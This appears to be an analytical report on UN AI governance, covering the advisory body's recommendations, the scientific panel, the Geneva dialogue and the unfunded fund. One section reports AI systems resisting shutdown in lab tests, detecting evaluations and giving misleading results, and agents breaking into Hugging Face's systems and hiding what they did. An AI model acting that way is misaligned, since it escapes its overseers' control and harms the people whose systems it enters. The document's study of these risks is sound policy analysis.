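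So far the panel has mostly described the problem. It wrote in its preliminary report that AI's use of energy, water and critical minerals is growing, that the Global South bears a disproportionate share of the damage, and that rising use of AI may cancel out gains in efficiency. Artigas's two aims conflict, because whenever a country takes up a use of AI it had been missing, it adds to the consumption she called unsustainable.

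### The case for putting control first

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, joined both chairs on a panel about the final report in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*, he called loss of control the biggest challenge in governing AI and asked how anyone could control the genie once it was out. He may have meant governments losing control of the technology as much as machines escaping human control. Either way, he was warning that some mistakes cannot be undone. A clinic that lacks a diagnostic tool this year can get one next year, although some patients will suffer in the meantime, but people who lose control of a very capable AI system may never regain it.

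Waiting for clear evidence of a risk is also dangerous, because by the time governments have it, it may be too late to act. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the "evidence dilemma" in its preliminary report. There is already worrying evidence about whether people can control AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise when they are being tested and produce misleading results, which makes tests for dangerous behaviour less reliable. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress and make control even harder.

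The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In a press release by the panel (2026), he said that as AI becomes more capable, "science currently cannot guarantee" that it will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

Two months later the panel had a real case to discuss. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one the AI's developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that all three were present. The panel was most concerned that current training methods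 can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

This is strong evidence against Manyika's 2024 view that the world was nowhere close to such a problem. It is not evidence that catastrophe is likely, because people stopped the incident and the panel's first explanation was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. The next day, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), a story in the Deccan Chronicle from the news agency AFP, reported that the panel was warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI.

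### The case for counting missed benefits

The chairs argued that AI's benefits are large and that the people who go without them are mostly poor, though they never claimed that control was unimportant. Artigas told UN News that humanity had achieved only 16% of the Sustainable Development Goals, and that AI could help with the rest by improving healthcare and reducing poverty. The scientific panel's report gives an example from India, where AI helped to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes causes, and saved thousands from going blind. Delaying such uses of AI harms patients like these.

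Both chairs also denied that safety and benefits compete. Artigas argued on PBS that people will adopt AI on a massive scale if they trust it, and that governance creates trust. Manyika said at the September 2024 panel that the public must feel that developers are accountable. This is a good argument for having rules, but a government cannot use it to decide where to put scarce money and expertise. People can also trust an untrustworthy system. The scientific panel noted that users often mistake confident language for reliability.

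How much people lose by not using AI is also uncertain. The Indian screening worked because an existing care network treated the patients identified. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48%, but students who relied on it did worse in a later test. A tutoring system that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results. Whether a school loses anything by not using AI therefore depends on which AI it would have used and how.

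The advisory body's experts had modest hopes for AI in poorer countries. In August 2024 the envoy's office asked 121 people about AI's benefits, and those who knew poorer countries well rated its likely effect there over the next three years. On a five-point scale where 2 meant a "minor positive impact", their ratings averaged 2.4 for economic activity, about 2.1 for health and education, and below 2 for both reducing poverty and reducing hunger.

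To decide between the two priorities, governments would need to know whether safeguards keep working as AI agents improve. It is unclear how much of the break-in at Hugging Face was due to poor security, which companies know how to fix, and how much to training that gives agents goals of their own, which nobody can yet reliably prevent. Independent testers could put agents in well-secured systems and see whether they still broke out, provided the agents could not tell they were being tested. To measure the benefits, researchers could compare similar districts with and without an AI service. That would show how much people lose without it, and whether they need AI more than they need clinics and teachers.

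Governments would also need to know whether controls on advanced agents delay useful services. The delay may be very small. The scientific panel found measurable gains from AI built for specific tasks, such as screening for disease or warning farmers of drought, and judged such systems easier to govern in high-stakes fields. The fear of losing control is mainly about general-purpose agents that act with little supervision, so a government could restrict those and still provide many of the benefits the chairs were afraid of missing.

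## What the report proposed and what governments did

In December 2023 the advisory body listed seven functions needed to govern AI, and in September 2024 it made seven recommendations. By then it had dropped most of what would have given an international institution power over anyone. The UN General Assembly has since carried out two of the recommendations by creating a scientific panel and a policy dialogue.

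### From seven functions to seven recommendations

The table sets each function that the UN AI Advisory Body listed, from softest to hardest, beside the recommendation that comes closest to it.

| Function in the interim report | Closest recommendation in the final report |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading and what it will change | Scientific panel |
| 2. Make countries' rules work together, under a framework endorsed at the UN | Policy dialogue |
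| 3. Harmonise technical standards and safety frameworks | Standards exchange |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI across borders, for instance through common arrangements for testing and liability | Data framework, in part |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | Capacity development network, global fund and data framework |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | Voluntary sharing of incidents at the policy dialogue |
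| 7. Hold countries and companies to agreed norms | None |

The remaining recommendation, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, was there to support the others.

The last two functions shrank the most. In the interim report, the members wrote that they could not rule out a rogue AI escaping control, and they wanted a global capability to monitor such dangers and respond quickly. One model for this was how central banks watch for risks to the whole financial system. Countries might jointly maintain emergency measures, including "off-switches". The members also thought the world might need legally binding norms and a way to enforce them. They expected negotiating norms to take 24 to 36 months, and setting up enforcement, verification and emergency response to take more than 36.

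The final report reduced monitoring to a request that governments voluntarily share information about incidents too big for their own agencies, plus occasional reports from the scientific panel on new risks. It mentions emergency response and enforcement only in a closing discussion of what a future agency might do. This is a weak answer to the body's own complaint that compliance in AI "often rests on voluntarism", because a government embarrassed by an incident has good reason to keep quiet about it.

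### The panel, the dialogue and the fund as the body designed them

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts from many disciplines. Governments could nominate candidates and experts could put themselves forward, as they had for the advisory body itself. Members would serve as volunteers in a personal capacity, for an initial period of three to five years. They would publish an annual report on AI's abilities, opportunities and risks, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports on urgent issues. They would mostly collect and explain other people's research. UN staff would support them but have no say over their findings.

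The body wanted the panel mainly because companies know far more about AI than the governments trying to regulate them. It also worried that financial interests may influence companies' research. Artigas told PBS that the panel was one of the most important recommendations because policymakers need evidence to make sensible rules.

The policy dialogue would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks. Governments would present their national approaches and companies and campaigners would contribute in separate parts of each session. The sessions would also cover the panel's reports, much as climate negotiators discuss those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The body argued that a permanent forum would be steadier than the AI summits, where the list of supporters kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland, for example,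 endorsed the declaration at Bletchley in 2023 but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later. The dialogue would not make binding decisions. Its value would be in getting countries that distrust one another used to talking, so that they could reach each other in a crisis.

The global fund was supposed to "put a floor under the AI divide". None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country, according to the final report. Hari Sreenivasan raised this on PBS and asked how a small country could begin. Artigas said this was the right question and offered the fund as part of the answer. The statistic is only a rough guide, because most of the clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, as the body conceded in a footnote.

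The body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. That sum included gifts in kind from companies, such as computing time, models, datasets and training courses. The fund could pay for shared computers to train small and medium-sized models, such as ones that teach farmers in their own language, and for datasets that no company has a commercial reason to make. Users would pay reasonable fees, and an independent board would oversee the money.

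Even $1 billion would not have gone far toward building the largest models. The body knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run, so the lower estimate would cover five such runs a year. The members acknowledged that they could not promise computing power that the richest countries struggle to get.

Raising money for the AI fund was going to be harder than spending it. The UN already had a fund for the Sustainable Development Goals, which received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017. To reach even the lower estimate, the AI fund would have needed about six times the existing fund's 2023 income, and companies would have had to give much more than before. Gifts in kind might be easier to get, since giving spare computing time costs a company less than giving cash, but they could leave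 poorer countries dependent on the donor's products.

### An agency or "a small coordination office"

The advisory body's terms of reference invited it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of an agency. But in May 2024 Artigas told the news agency Lusa, "I don't think there is room for an agency," as Notícias ao Minuto reported. She wanted "a small coordination office" instead. She considered the plan very feasible and thought the difficulty would be convincing everyone that it was right. In Geneva that August, she told reporters that states were free to adopt the advice or not.

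The chairs kept to this position after publication. In their joint op-ed in The Jordan Times, *Unlocking AI’s potential for all* (2024), they described the AI office as a hub that would reduce the cost of cooperation and did not raise the possibility of an agency.

The body gave three reasons for not proposing an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement. Nobody had yet made the case for one, governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the members wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year. The last two reasons concern what governments would accept in 2024 rather than whether an agency would be a good idea.

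Some people at the UN that September wanted firmer rules. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission, stressed the need for enforceable regulation at an event the day before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact.

The body's own final report contains much of the best argument for an agency. The members pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has comprehensive inspection agreements with 182 states. Countries accept limits on nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. A similar bargain on AI could give poorer countries computing power and research in exchange for accepting safety rules, which would make both promises more credible. The members also warned that AI moves so fast that governments may respond too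 late if they wait for a threat to emerge.

They suggested what might justify an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is arguably evidence of the first, although people contained it. Because an agency would take years to negotiate, governments would have to start well before they were sure they needed one.

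Governments that want less global governance can also quote the advisory body. Its members called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable" because countries' interests differ so much. Nuclear material is easier to inspect because it is scarce and mostly under state control. The members admitted that AI is spread across industry and that AI weapons will not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

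The United States has the most influence here because many of the leading developers are American. US law already applies to them, while a UN agency could inspect them only if Washington agreed. So an American official can reasonably argue that a new institution would add cost and delay without adding much control. The Biden administration called new UN mechanisms premature, and the Trump administration has rejected a global framework altogether. But this position leaves other countries exposed to US decisions in which they have no say.

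The advisory body had options between an agency and a discussion forum. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members review one another's rules, and falling short damages a country's reputation. In aviation, governments enforce common safety standards by restricting access to their markets. The body called both useful templates for AI but recommended neither, although peer review would have preserved more of its seventh function without the expense of an inspectorate.

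### From the Global Digital Compact to a working panel

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which drew on the advisory body's report, but it never adopted the report itself. Sweden and Zambia had steered the Compact through the negotiations. In it, governments committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue but were less firm about money. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, said at the event where Vestager also spoke that the Compact "encourages" a global fund.

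Governments then took eleven months to negotiate the details. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* records that the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The same resolution created the dialogue. The panel has 40 members, in the middle of the range the advisory body had suggested. It first met on 3 March 2026, with Guterres attending in New York, and its members first gathered in person in Madrid in April.

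They published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after that first meeting. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. This was fast for an international scientific body, but the report came 21 months after the Compact. The advisory body had thought in its interim report that regular scientific assessment could be in place within 6 to 12 months.

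Salvaggio (2026) soon criticized the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He compared it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU and argued that it leaves out the people who build and train AI systems. He noted that the panel does recognize human responsibility in a bullet point on page 38, which attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. But governments are more likely to copy the definition into law than the bullet point, and its wording could then make it harder to hold developers responsible. That difficulty was half of what the advisory body meant by a governance deficit.

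### How independent the panel is

Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, analysed the panel for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. He argued that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, which conflict because people won't trust the science if governments interfere and won't use it if scientists ignore governments. In the climate and biodiversity panels, governments help to choose the questions and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. Approving the climate panel's reports has become harder as the subject has become more political.

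The AI panel has more freedom. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and to have a bigger part in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence it. The advisory body had also asked for the panel to be independent, and governments largely kept that part of its design.

Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN. Oweke described UN agencies competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. Member states therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical help. They would not let its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the panel's secretariat, and turned instead to a working group drawn from many agencies.

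The panel's independence from companies is more doubtful. Oweke found that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to a donor is less direct than a salary from a developer, and neither proves that anyone changed a finding. But both matter because the panel's main asset is that governments can trust it when they cannot trust the companies.

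Oweke had identified a weakness that makes such cases harder to settle. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how it should get its rules of procedure. In the climate and biodiversity panels, all member states decide those rules together, including their conflict-of-interest policies. The AI panel's freedom from governments leaves no obvious outside authority to decide which ties are acceptable.

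### The Geneva dialogue and the vote in November

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, in the same week as ITU's AI for Good summit. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the dialogue. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The proposed themes included AI's social and economic effects, the AI divide, and safe and trustworthy AI. The 2025 resolution sets the second meeting for New York in 2027, so governments have chosen one meeting a year instead of the two the advisory body wanted.

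The dialogue gives every country a seat, including the 118 that had joined none of the seven initiatives the body counted. The Center on International Cooperation found that it has not brought them to agreement. Countries were still divided in late November 2026, when a General Assembly committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The resolution had the support of 43% of the countries that took part, with 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

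Russia had proposed the draft, which backs the work of the panel and the dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations, as Алешин (2026) reported for Russian state television's news site in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. Chumakov was speaking as an advocate who had just won the vote. A vote against a Russian text is also poor evidence of opposition to the panel, since richer countries had argued for the panel's independence. But the vote suggests that support for the UN's work on AI has become part of a wider geopolitical contest, something the chairs had hoped to avoid.

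### The fund and the other four proposals

The fund has fared worst of the three proposals the chairs promoted most. As far as the public record shows, it had received no money by late 2026. The Compact did not oblige any government to pay, and the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power to give, are competing over the technology the fund was supposed to share.

The General Assembly did not create the other four institutions in its 2025 resolution either, though parts of them now exist elsewhere. The capacity development network would have linked training centres in every region, each offering expertise and computing time. The dialogue now covers capacity building, with an emphasis on using existing UN programmes, so countries can discuss shortages of expertise and computing time there but have no new network to relieve them.

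The AI office would have served the panel and the dialogue and advised the Secretary-General. Its nearest equivalent is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but member states refused to give that office the panel's secretariat, one of the main jobs the advisory body had intended for the AI office.

The number of AI standards from the main international bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but these bodies had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness" and "safety". The standards exchange was a response to this growth, and would have kept a register of definitions and looked for gaps. The data framework would have offered model contracts and common principles for sharing the data on which developers train AI. The advisory body wanted ITU and its counterparts to start the exchange, and the UN's trade law commission to start the data framework. These existing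 organisations can do much of this work without a new institution or a vote in the General Assembly.

### Artigas's measure of success

On PBS, Sreenivasan asked Artigas what success would look like in five years. She answered with next steps, the first of which was to win member states' support in the coming vote on the Compact. She said that even if governments did not adopt all the recommendations, the body would have raised the challenges and started a conversation.

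Her answer set a very low bar, which the advisory body met almost at once. A conversation about governing AI was already under way in 2024, and her complaint was that it left out most countries and held nobody to account. The dialogue has dealt with much of the first problem, but neither it nor the panel can make a developer do anything. The advisory body's interim report allowed 36 months for negotiating norms, binding or otherwise, and that period ends in December 2026.
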